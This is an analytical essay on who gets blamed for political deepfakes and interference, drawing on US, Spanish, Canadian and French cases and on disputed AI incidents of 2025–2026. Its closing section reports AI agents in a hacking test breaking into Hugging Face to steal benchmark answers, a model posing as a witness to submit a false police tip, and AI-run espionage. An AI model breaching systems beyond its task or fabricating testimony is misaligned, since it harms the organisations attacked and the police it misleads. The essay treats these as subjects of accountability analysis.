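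The Oregon case shows why the pattern in AI advertisements shouldn't be applied to disputed footage. Republican groups may well make most of the AI ads, but the clip of Fai was real. The groups in the count also sign their ads and have to answer to lawyers and donors. Nobody has counted how people who post anonymously divide by party. Even in Texas, a voter who had seen three Republican-made fakes of Talarico by September would have been wrong to blame Republicans for the fourth, which was the most damaging.

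Rivals within a party also make fakes of each other, so during a primary the other party is a poor first guess for who made an anonymous fake. KEYT reports that an attack ad from Paxton's campaign in the Republican Senate primary made extensive use of a fake of the incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic deepfake that Andrew Cuomo's team issued in New York's mayoral race to smear Zohran Mamdani, a fellow Democrat, though by the general election Cuomo was running as an independent. The paper also lists fakes shared by Governor Gavin Newsom of California and by the Trump White House.

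Wack and colleagues classified 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. Only 11.6%, about eight, were both realistic and negative. Another 78.3% were plainly unrealistic and needed no forensic analysis, such as images of Trump with a squirrel that had become a mascot for opponents of government overreach. Statistics on "political deepfakes" mostly describe this unrealistic material. The deepfakes that start disputes over authorship are a small and possibly quite different group.

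The platform where a fake appears can matter as much as the party split. In their Canadian study, Livernoche and colleagues found a higher rate of AI images among right-leaning accounts, which posted 5,075 of the flagged images, compared with 2,488 from left-leaning accounts. The right's share was 67% overall and 74% on X, but only 7% on Bluesky, where few right-leaning accounts post and the two groups had nearly the same rate of AI images (1.7% on the right and 2.0% on the left). A Canadian who blamed the right for an AI image would therefore usually have been correct on X but almost always wrong on Bluesky.

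Those figures are uncertain for two reasons. Accounts whose politics the researchers could not infer posted 31% of the flagged images. The detector also wrongly flags about 0.8% of genuine images, which has little effect on the X figures but could account for around 40% of the flags on Bluesky, where so few images were flagged.

Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, reports on a McGill University study of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that put AI voices over the faces of real influencers. Over three months, some 3,000 of their videos drew more than 20 million views. The videos concerned Alberta's referendum, provincial elections and the US midterms, and set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other. The researchers could not determine who ran the network, but their best estimate was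 that it operated from outside North America, possibly from east or south Asia. Either side in Alberta could have accused the other and cited a plausible motive, but the accusation would probably have been wrong.

### Why the solved cases mislead

Few people outside Canada will hear of that network, because there is little to report about an unsolved case. The cases that become well known are the solved ones, and some kinds of forger are much easier to catch than others. Kramer could be traced through a payment, a magician and phone records. Storm-1516 reuses its scripts and accounts. A lone supporter who makes one clip on a home computer and never posts again leaves almost no evidence.

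Solved cases can give a misleading picture of who makes anonymous fakes. In an invented example, supporters of the target's rival make 140 of 200 fakes, foreign states make 40, and people on the target's own side make 20. Investigators solve 5% of the fakes by the rival's supporters (7), 50% of the foreign ones (20) and 20% of those from the target's own side (4). The rival's supporters make 70% of all the fakes but only 23% of the solved ones. A reader who saw only the solved cases would conclude that partisans who blame the other side are usually wrong, when in this example they are usually right.

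News value further distorts the record of cases. Editors have more reason to cover a Democrat who faked Biden, or a newsroom that called a real flag fake, than another Republican ad about a Democrat. Mistaken accusations are also better documented than correct ones. The Oregon editors had to publish a retraction, and columnists wrote about it, while a correct guess becomes part of the story and nobody notes who made it first. Fakes that were never detected don't appear in any list.

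The six cases here have the same problem. They were also picked for their different endings, so their proportions don't show how often the first blame is right. The cases do show that each kind of error occurs, and that a reasonable person could have made most of these errors.

A better sample would include every disputed recording that fact-checkers received during one campaign. Researchers would note whom each side blamed on the first day and follow every case, however unremarkable, for at least a year. Most might never be solved, just as the EU's specialists left 65% of incidents unattributed. Researchers would then have to report a range for how often the accusers were right, counting every unsolved case as a wrong accusation for the low end and as a correct one for the high end.

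## How governments have attributed interference and acted on it

Officials who publicly blame a foreign state for a fake or a leak usually answer to a party with something at stake. If party interest determined the timing, they would name a culprit early when the news helped their side and late or never when it hurt. The United States offers a rough test of this because both parties have held the White House while foreign states worked against one candidate or the other.

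### The slow attribution of 2016

In 2016, Russian military intelligence leaked stolen emails to damage the Democratic nominee, Hillary Clinton. The Obama administration did not publicly blame Russia until 115 days after the hack became news, even though doing so sooner would have helped its own party's candidate.

The third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published under a Republican chairman, is the best record of how slowly officials recognized the interference. Most of the officials the committee interviewed learned of the hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) from the *Washington Post* on June 14, 2016, because the DNC had taken the story to the newspaper. They thought it was ordinary espionage, and still thought so in mid-July, a month after an online persona under Russian control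 began publishing the stolen documents. In late July, CIA director John Brennan brought the White House secret intelligence that changed their minds.

For the next two months, officials mostly acted in private. Brennan warned the head of Russia's security service on August 4, then briefed the eight congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence, one at a time, between August 11 and September 6. President Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China on September 5. On September 22, two senior Democrats in Congress, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, issued their own statement, the first public attribution from anyone in government. The administration followed on October 7, 32 days before the vote.

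The committee lists six constraints on the administration, starting with the politicized atmosphere. Obama was campaigning for Clinton nearly every day in September and October, and Trump was telling crowds that the election was rigged. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, recalled concern in the White House about "putting a hand on the scale". Officials also feared that a warning would itself make people doubt the vote, and that Russia would retaliate against voting systems.

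The earlier rule for when to punish a suspect counts only the cost of accusing the wrong party. Obama's officials expected to pay a price even if they were right. Call that price K, with W again the cost of accusing an innocent party and D the cost of sparing a guilty one. Accusing is then better only when

p > (W + K) ÷ (W + D)

With W at 4 and D at 1, the threshold is 0.8 if accusing has no added downside (K = 0) and 0.9 if K is 0.5. If K reaches 1, equal to D, no amount of evidence is enough.

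The Obama administration tried to reduce the political risk of blaming Russia for election interference by asking Republicans to share it. On September 8, 2016, officials briefed congressional leaders and asked for a bipartisan statement that Russia was responsible. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, recalled Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell replying that "you security people should be careful that you're not getting used". Senator Richard Burr, a Republican who also attended, remembered McConnell asking whether a public letter would itself feed the doubts Russia wanted to create. McConnell may well have said both. Nobody made a transcript, and Democratic senator Ron Wyden complained in his minority views that this made it impossible to hold anyone to account.

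The leaders of both parties wrote to state election officials on September 28, but they warned only of "malefactors" and did not mention Russia. Party interest, or at least the need for both parties' signatures, seems to have changed the letter's content. Avril Haines, Obama's deputy national security adviser, said the difficulty of getting the letter led the administration to temper its response.

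Officials who said they delayed to avoid looking partisan gave that explanation after their side had lost, and it is a flattering one. It is also incomplete, since national security adviser Susan Rice said the intelligence agencies took longer than the White House had hoped to reach a unified, high-confidence conclusion. Still, FBI director James Comey's conduct at the time supports the explanation. He proposed an opinion article on the interference in September, but declined to sign the October statement because it was too close to the election, even though he agreed with its contents.

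The October 7 statement was also cautious. The agencies attributed the email thefts to the Russian government but declined to attribute the scanning of state election systems, although most of the scanning came from servers run by a Russian company. The statement did not say which candidate Russia favored. Brennan testified in 2017 that he had told the congressional leaders before the election that Russia wanted to help Trump. If he remembered correctly, the administration left the more partisan part of what it believed out of the public statement.

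The announcement had little effect. About half an hour after the agencies released it, the *Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted of groping women, and half an hour after that WikiLeaks began releasing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman.

Responses that didn't require naming a culprit moved faster. In August, Homeland Security secretary Jeh Johnson offered states help with securing their election systems without mentioning Russia, and by October 10, 33 states had asked for it. Some state officials had resisted because they suspected a federal takeover of elections. The administration did not punish Russia until December 29, when it expelled 35 Russian officials and sanctioned nine individuals and organizations. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the administration's earlier private warnings had not worked, although officials believed they had.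 Russian military hackers were still looking for weaknesses in county election websites in October, and days before the vote they sent more than 100 malicious emails to election offices and organizations in Florida.

Five Republican senators on the committee wrote that the constraints did not excuse such a weak response. Wyden blamed Republican leaders too, and argued that a warning should not depend on the support of both parties when one party stands to gain from the attack. The committee as a whole recommended telling the public about such campaigns as soon as possible, even if the information is incomplete.

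### One day in 2024

On October 24, 2024, a video spread that appeared to show someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. County officials said the same day that it was fake. The next day, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly attributed it to Russia. The agencies said they based this judgment on information available to them and on the earlier activities of Russian operators, including other videos (ODNI, 2024).

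A week later the agencies attributed another video to Russia, in which a man claiming to be a Haitian immigrant said he was voting several times in Georgia for Kamala Harris. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called it "obviously fake" and probably the work of Russian troll farms, RFE/RL reported. On November 1 ODNI (2024) and its partners agreed, on much the same basis as before. Raffensperger's statement was more credible than the same statement from a Democrat, because the video would have helped his party's candidate if people had believed it. CISA's *Election Threat Updates* also lists a third joint statement, on November 4, about Russia's attempts to undermine confidence in the election.

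In 2024, as in 2016, Democrats held the White House and a Russian operation was hurting their nominee. Party interest therefore can't explain why the government took months to attribute the interference in 2016 and a day in 2024.

Some of the difference comes from the evidence. The videos resembled earlier Russian ones, and local officials had already shown that they were false. Accusing Russia of making a video is also a smaller step than accusing it of stealing a party's emails, and the government was not about to expel diplomats over it. The government had also changed by then. It had adopted procedures for notifying the public about foreign influence, and Congress had provided for a Foreign Malign Influence Center, which ODNI opened in 2022 to bring the agencies' work together. Officials who routinely attribute fakes take less political risk with each announcement, because it no longer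 looks like a favor to a candidate.

That August, the same three agencies had also attributed an attack on Trump's campaign, blaming Iran nine days after the campaign disclosed that hackers had stolen its documents. This gave voters who suspected the agencies of working for Harris some reason to reconsider.

But the agencies published none of the evidence behind the attributions. Ruth, who thought there was a 50% chance that an agency's verdict was fixed, would have had no reason to change her estimate after reading these announcements.

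### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration closed or shrank much of this system in its first year. On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared intelligence about foreign operations with platforms and other agencies. She said this would free resources for more pressing work and end the risk of "weaponization". That month CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election security and misinformation, and it then stopped funding a center through which local election offices shared threat information. Before taking over the Department of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem had told senators that CISA had strayed from its mission by working on misinformation. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would cut her office nearly in half. She called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant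 and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship.

The charge of censorship has some basis. During the 2020 campaign, local officials flagged posts as false and CISA staff forwarded them to social media companies. Some of the posts were by Americans. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the government had broken the law.

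Republicans also remembered a bad attribution from October 2020, when 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter about emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. They wrote that the emails had the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation, but admitted that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Joe Biden cited the letter in a debate. Federal prosecutors later used data from the laptop at Hunter Biden's trial. The signatories no longer held office, but many voters must have taken the letter for something like an agency's verdict.

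Neither complaint applies directly to the joint statements of 2024. In those statements, the agencies told the public who had made a video, which is different from asking a platform to remove an American's post. The administration could have ended such requests and kept making public attributions.

Critics argued that the cuts left the country exposed. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) notes that the administration was warning about foreign disinformation over the conflict in Iran while dismantling the centers that tracked it. In a January 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, objected that bipartisan legislation had created the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Gabbard had said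 that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, would take over some of the center's work. By July, Himes and Carson (2026) were asking about reports that the council was also losing analysts.

The administration also reopened the 2016 attribution. In July 2025 Gabbard released a report by House Republicans that disputed how the agencies had concluded that Putin wanted Trump to win. According to the Washington Examiner's *GOP shows little appetite for relitigating John Brennan's Russiagate claims*, she did not directly rebut the finding that Russia had interfered, but suggested that it rested on false intelligence from the Obama years. Some House Republicans, including Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford, were willing to pursue the matter, but others in the party were not. Warner replied in *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard's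 Release of Partisan HPSCI* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) that a partisan document had put sensitive sources at risk. In 2025 the two parties were still arguing mostly about Russia's motive, which officials had left out of the October 2016 statement.

### A classified assessment in October 2026

By 2026, Republicans held the White House and the Russian operations mainly targeted Democrats, so the administration now had a partisan reason to stay silent about them.

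*US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (NV, 2026) cites a September 18 New York Times report that classified assessments had concluded the Kremlin had authorized a new online campaign. Officials told the newspaper that the campaign looked smaller and less coordinated than some earlier ones. A network had posted apparently AI-generated videos about Democratic Senate candidates, some made to look like CNN or BBC reports. Graphika, the company that later traced the false accusation against James Talarico to the Russian operation Storm-1516, made the public attribution.

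Congress then received an assessment, which Warner and Himes described to reporters on October 21, 13 days before the vote. They said Russia was trying to hurt Democrats and erode confidence in voting, China was making targeted efforts of its own, and no country was trying to hack voting systems or alter votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They declined to give details because the document was classified.

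Both men were Democrats, so voters had to take this account from people with a party interest in giving it, and the two chose what to stress. Warner told reporters that Russia was "going after Democrats", although Meduza adds that both men thought Russia could also target Republicans who support Ukraine. Their account still seems broadly right, since it agrees with the September reporting and private researchers' findings.

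The White House and ODNI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. No Republican on either intelligence committee appears to have confirmed or disputed the description that day, but Crawford arranged another election security briefing for the House committee the following week. Warner and Himes also credited the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, with giving them better access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

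Some of the fake videos seemed to show Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza reported in a headline that US intelligence had blamed Russia for them, but its article attributed the claim to Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts and had warned about the videos in early September. In published accounts of their remarks, Warner and Himes did not mention the celebrities, and Warner cited news reports when he named two Democratic candidates targeted by AI-made ads. No American agency appears to have publicly attributed the celebrity videos, so readers of the headline would have credited the government with a finding that came from volunteers and researchers.

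The silence fits party interest, but several earlier cases do not.

| Operation | White House | Party it mainly hurt | First public attribution by the executive branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Democratic emails, 2016 | Democratic | Democratic | 115 days after the theft became news |
| Russian campaign against Biden, 2020 | Republican | Democratic | Three months before the vote |
| Theft from Trump's campaign, 2024 | Democratic | Republican | 9 days after the campaign disclosed it |
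| Pennsylvania ballot video, 2024 | Democratic | Democratic | The next day |
| Russian videos about Democrats, 2026 | Republican | Democratic | None found as of October 23 |

The 2020 campaign is the closest match to 2026. That August, William Evanina, who led the government's counterintelligence center under Trump, announced that Russia was working to denigrate Biden. A Republican administration could therefore publish such a finding, but in July Homeland Security officials had held back a bulletin on Russian claims about Biden's mental health. Brian Murphy, the department's intelligence chief, alleged that the acting secretary, Chad Wolf, had stopped it because it made Trump look bad. Wolf said it was badly written. The department released a revised version in September, and its inspector general later found that the handling had departed from normal procedure and risked looking political.

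By 2026, the units responsible for announcing such findings were gone or much smaller. The agencies were still collecting intelligence and briefing Congress, so the cuts seem to have affected public warning more than detection. The effect of the cuts cannot be separated from that of party interest, because the administration that made the cuts also stood to gain from silence, and five cases are too few to separate the two statistically.

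*Reuters exclusive reveals White House suppressed ODNI voting machine vulnerability report* (The Standing, 2026) gives more direct evidence on a related subject. It summarizes a Reuters story, based on three unnamed sources, about an unclassified report on weaknesses in voting machines. According to the sources, White House officials delayed the report for months. Some worried that it would lower Republican voters' confidence, and others that it did not do enough to support Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. If the sources are right, party interest affected the timing and content of an official document, but the document concerned software flaws and named no culprit.

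Roll Call's *Trump's questionable claims cast doubt over midterms as Dems fret* (2026) describes Trump's prime-time address in July as peddling unfounded theories about the 2020 election. Democrats feared that he would next make a false accusation about the midterms, and Warner and Himes rehearsed how to respond if he alleged foreign interference. Matishak reports that they asked Clayton and the CIA director to be available on Election Day, so that Himes could at least say on television that no briefing supported the claim.

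### Madrid, March 2004

Three days before an election in 2004, Spain's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA for a bombing that jihadists had carried out. On the morning of March 11, ten bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid and killed more than 190 people. By early afternoon the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, had told the country he had no doubt ETA was responsible. At Spain's urging, the United Nations Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day.

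The governing People's Party had a strong interest in whether ETA or jihadists were blamed. It had campaigned on its hard line against ETA, and it had supported the invasion of Iraq against the wishes of most Spaniards. Voters would probably rally to it after an ETA attack, but might see a jihadist attack as a consequence of its support for the war.

Even so, it was reasonable to suspect ETA at first. The group had killed more than 800 people over several decades, and two weeks earlier police had stopped a van carrying half a tonne of its explosives toward Madrid. The Basque regional president, a nationalist who opposed the governing party, also blamed ETA that morning.

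The case for ETA then weakened quickly. That afternoon police examined a van near a station the trains had passed through and found detonators and a tape of Quranic verses. Overnight they found an unexploded bomb in a bag, with a mobile phone whose card led them to a shop run by Moroccans. Suppose an analyst began 90% confident that ETA was responsible, and that each of these discoveries was ten times as likely if jihadists were responsible than if ETA was. The van would lower that confidence to 47%, and the phone would lower it to 8%. These numbers are invented, but the ministers' position would be hard to defend with any plausible numbers. Acebes was still presenting ETA as the main line of inquiry on March 12. He announced the first arrests on the evening of March 13, while crowds were protesting outside the party's offices. The Socialists, who had been behind in the polls, won the next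 day.

It is unclear how much the misattribution contributed to the election result. The economist José Montalvo compared the votes of residents with those of Spaniards abroad, who had voted before the attack, and found that the bombing had a large effect. His method cannot separate anger at the government's account from anger about Iraq or from the shock of the bombing itself. Some newspapers and politicians on the right spent years suggesting that ETA was involved, despite the evidence against it. In 2007, a court found no ETA involvement.

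The Madrid case resembles an anonymous fake in its timing and motive, and in how a reasonable first guess can become a position that ministers defend. In other respects Madrid was an easier case. Nobody doubted that the bombs were real, and the police had physical evidence and hundreds of investigators. They kept tracing the phone regardless of what ministers told the press, so the misattribution affected what the public heard more than it affected the investigation. Hale's clip would leave no evidence comparable to the bag, and a government that named the wrong forger three days before the vote could probably keep repeating the accusation until the polls closed.

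### Canada's threshold

In Canada, five officials, rather than ministers, decide whether to warn the public about election interference. They are the country's top civil servant, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the senior officials of the justice, public safety and foreign affairs departments. The threshold for a warning is a threat to a free and fair election, whoever is behind it.

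The panel served during the elections of 2019, 2021 and 2025 and has never issued a warning. That may mean nothing serious happened or that the threshold for a warning is too high. The hardest case came in 2021, when Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament from British Columbia, lost his seat. False claims about his bill to register foreign agents had spread on the Chinese-language platform WeChat. Government monitors had noticed the claims but could not establish whether Beijing was behind them. Conservatives later argued that Chinese interference had lost them several seats. Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that interference had not changed which party governed but might have affected the result in a few districts.

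A national threshold misses that kind of harm, because a fake can make one candidate lose without compromising the general election as a whole. Hale's clip could decide a governor's race, but a comparable attack on one Canadian candidate might never meet the panel's threshold.

The weekly press briefings of the 2025 campaign added a way for officials to name a source of interference without declaring an emergency. At the April 7 briefing, officials from the security agencies announced that a WeChat account with links to the Chinese Communist Party had been pushing posts about the Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, some flattering and some hostile. Two weeks later they described an operation against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. A Liberal government was in office both times. Because the briefings were already scheduled, holding one was not a political signal.

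### France's published evidence

In 2021, France set up Viginum, an agency within a secretariat that serves the prime minister, to detect foreign digital interference. Its analysts search public online material for misleading content that spreads artificially and on a large scale, shows signs of foreign involvement, and threatens the nation's interests. They describe an operation's methods and infrastructure, but ministers decide whether to accuse a state.

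Unlike the American agencies, Viginum routinely publishes its findings. In February 2024 it described a network of 193 websites that republished Russian propaganda. Its May 2025 study of Storm-1516 covered 77 of the operation's campaigns and described the recurring accounts, sites and staging that link them. Outside researchers can check this list and compare the next suspicious video with it. A published method gives someone like Ruth something other than the agency's honesty to rely on.

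In late October 2023, weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel, people in Paris found blue Stars of David stenciled on dozens of buildings. Many politicians and commentators took them for a homegrown antisemitic threat. On November 9 the foreign ministry, using Viginum's work, announced that about 1,100 automated accounts from a Russian network had spread pictures of the stars, and that the network had been the first to post them. The ministry had evidence of who amplified the images, which is weaker than evidence of who ordered the painting. Prosecutors were separately investigating a Moldovan couple and a possible sponsor abroad.

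The announcement came within about ten days, which was quick for France. Viginum's longer studies usually appear months after the operations they describe, too late for voters in a race like Hale's. Publishing them also shows operators which habits give them away. Viginum, like the EU's analysts, looks only for foreign interference. If a local consultant had made Hale's clip, the agency might find no foreign network behind it, but it would have no mandate to look for the consultant.

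## Disputes over cause in the serious AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

If Hale's clip is fake, a person decided to make it. After a serious AI incident, investigators have to consider domestic rivals, foreign states and accidents, and also whether an AI system did something nobody told it to do. That last possibility can be hard to tell apart from the others. For example, an AI system that breaks into a company on its own leaves much the same traces as one that a spy is directing.

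Investigators who leave an escaped AI system off their list of suspects cannot reach that explanation by weighing evidence. In an invented example, investigators blame a break-in on criminals (60%), a foreign state (38%) or an AI system that escaped from a developer's own test (2%). They then learn that the intruder ignored money and took the answers to a *benchmark*, a standard test of what AI can do. If criminals and spies would do that one time in a hundred, and an escaped test system half the time, the probability of an escaped system rises from 2% to 51%, but it stays at zero for an investigator who started it at zero.

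Something close to this happened in July 2026. By then the best-known AI-run attack had a government behind it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that hackers had used Claude to spy on about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. It said Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Its staff had noticed the activity in mid-September, two months before this public attribution, and had spent about ten days mapping it, closing accounts and warning victims.

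The announcement claimed that a model did most of the work, that one group controlled the accounts, and that the group worked for China. Anthropic could check the model's share of the work against its own logs, which outsiders don't have. It published very little of its reasoning for linking the group to China. Security researchers objected that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, the network addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same intruder and compare it with known groups. Some also doubted that Claude had worked so independently, since by Anthropic's account the model had sometimes invented credentials and exaggerated its findings. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second, saying the attack had made thousands of requests,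 often several per second.

These objections weaken the claim about China more than the claim about Claude. Anthropic may well be right about both, but readers have to take the claim about China on trust, as they did with the American agencies' joint statements of 2024. Anthropic also sells AI for defending computers, so it stands to gain when people fear AI attacks.

### The breach of Hugging Face

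Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network and carried out the whole attack. The company did not know which model had powered the agents, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses implied that a hostile person was behind the attack, and the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

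The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. They had broken in to steal the answers to the test. After OpenAI admitted this on July 21, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The July 16 post does not mention this suspicion. Delangue may have had good reasons to keep it private, but his account is weak evidence of what the company believed earlier because he gave it after learning the answer.

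OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies found the connection. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity in their research network, but they saw no link to the break-in. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account at a third company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

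That is far stronger evidence than investigators usually have about an anonymous fake. Traces in two companies' records matched, even though one of the companies had a strong interest in their not matching. Identifying the source still depended on luck. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI might not have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not analyzed it first.

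OpenAI dates the companies' first contact to July 17, but four people, including a Hugging Face co-founder, told Reuters that it took place on July 20. Both could be right if a routine customer inquiry on July 17 did not count as a conversation. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but, according to Fox Business, did not say what they were. The companies also described the break-in differently. OpenAI's first statement mentioned stolen credentials, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The technical report shows that the agents used the credentials to upload the dataset, so each company had described part of the same attack.

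Once the source was clear, people argued about who was responsible. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that talk of a rogue AI takes pressure off the company, even though people decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University replies, in effect, that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Lin distinguishes the person at the keys from the party ultimately responsible. Cools is talking about the responsible party, and Shea-Blymyer about who was at the keys, which in this case was an AI system.

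OpenAI's own findings support both men. The company calls the agents' actions unintended, but it ran the agents with certain safeguards disabled. It also found that its training may have rewarded similar behavior, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have told it to preserve documents.

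### A tip that nobody questioned

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote as if it were a witness who had seen a person matching the description near the scene. It had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

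Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published its report two days later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police staff found the submission in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

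Nobody disputed the cause of the false tip, because only Anthropic could have known it. To the police, an AI-written tip looks like any other false tip, and if a detective had read this one, they would probably have suspected a prankster or a mistaken neighbor. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so it could have blamed its instructions rather than its model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) instead groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

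### The outages of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for several hours, and airlines canceled about 12,462 flights. Banks, Microsoft and a US surveillance agency also had outages that week.

Within a day or two, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accused the contractor L3Harris of incompetence. The FAA's findings were less definite. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026), a flood of connection attempts had destabilized old telecommunications equipment, and investigators had identified a radio site in Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a router, and a radar site in Texas as potential sources. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, notes that the findings were preliminary and the exact technical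 conditions uncertain.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then suggested on Fox News that AI was to blame. He cited "one guy in the tech industry", whom he did not name, and said the explanation made sense to him. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, notes that the FAA had introduced an AI tool for routing aircraft a few days before the shutdown, so many people already suspected it. The timing is weak evidence, because agencies introduce new software constantly and a router installation was under way at one of the suspected sites.

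On November 18 the White House said it had found no sign of a coordinated cyberattack or a hostile actor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said organizations had been taking systems offline to fix security flaws, and some had not restarted properly. Neither the FAA nor the White House linked the outages to AI, but the Associated Press found an indirect connection, since organizations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had discovered. The claim that AI caused the outages could mean that an AI system broke something, or that people broke something while fixing those flaws. Mullin seems to have meant the first, since he described software that rewrites code and sets off further changes.

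Duffy and Mullin serve in the same Republican cabinet, so party loyalty does not explain the first disagreement. Partisanship appeared in the reaction, where Democrats were prominent among Mullin's critics. One of them, Representative Ted Lieu, asked for facts without naming another culprit and said the cause might be AI, ordinary software bugs or old equipment.

| Event | First public explanation | Later finding | Who held the evidence | Time to the finding |
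|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A Chinese state group using Claude | No public finding has confirmed or refuted it | Anthropic | About 2 months after Anthropic noticed it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unknown attacker using an unknown model | OpenAI's own models, during a test | Both companies | 8 days after the intrusion ended |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | None | Claude Haiku 4.5, during an automated task | Anthropic | 83 days to the public report |
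| Ground stop, November 2026 | A contractor, then AI | Network overload, with two possible sources | The FAA and its contractor | Still preliminary after a week |

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to state a cause.

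The cause still matters because it affects whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. The definition covers the theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and loss of control, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so a duty to report it would probably depend on the deception clause. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not escape, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents deceived anyone. A developer that sincerely blames a network setting instead of its model's behavior may conclude that it has nothing to report.

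The 15 days also begin at discovery. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the Philadelphia tip, so it would have met the deadline even if the law had covered the tip.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The version legislators first passed in 2025 required reports to include the date, the reason the event qualified and a plain description, but it too did not require the cause. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Unlike a reporting deadline, an audit might uncover an event like the Philadelphia tip before the company does.

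### Five ways a dispute could spoil the response

None of these four events shows responders waiting to find a culprit before containing the harm. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials without knowing who had broken in, and the FAA stopped departures before anybody had an explanation. The nearest precedent is 2016, when fear of looking partisan delayed a public warning about Russia but not technical help for the states. A delay to containment is therefore an inference rather than a documented effect.

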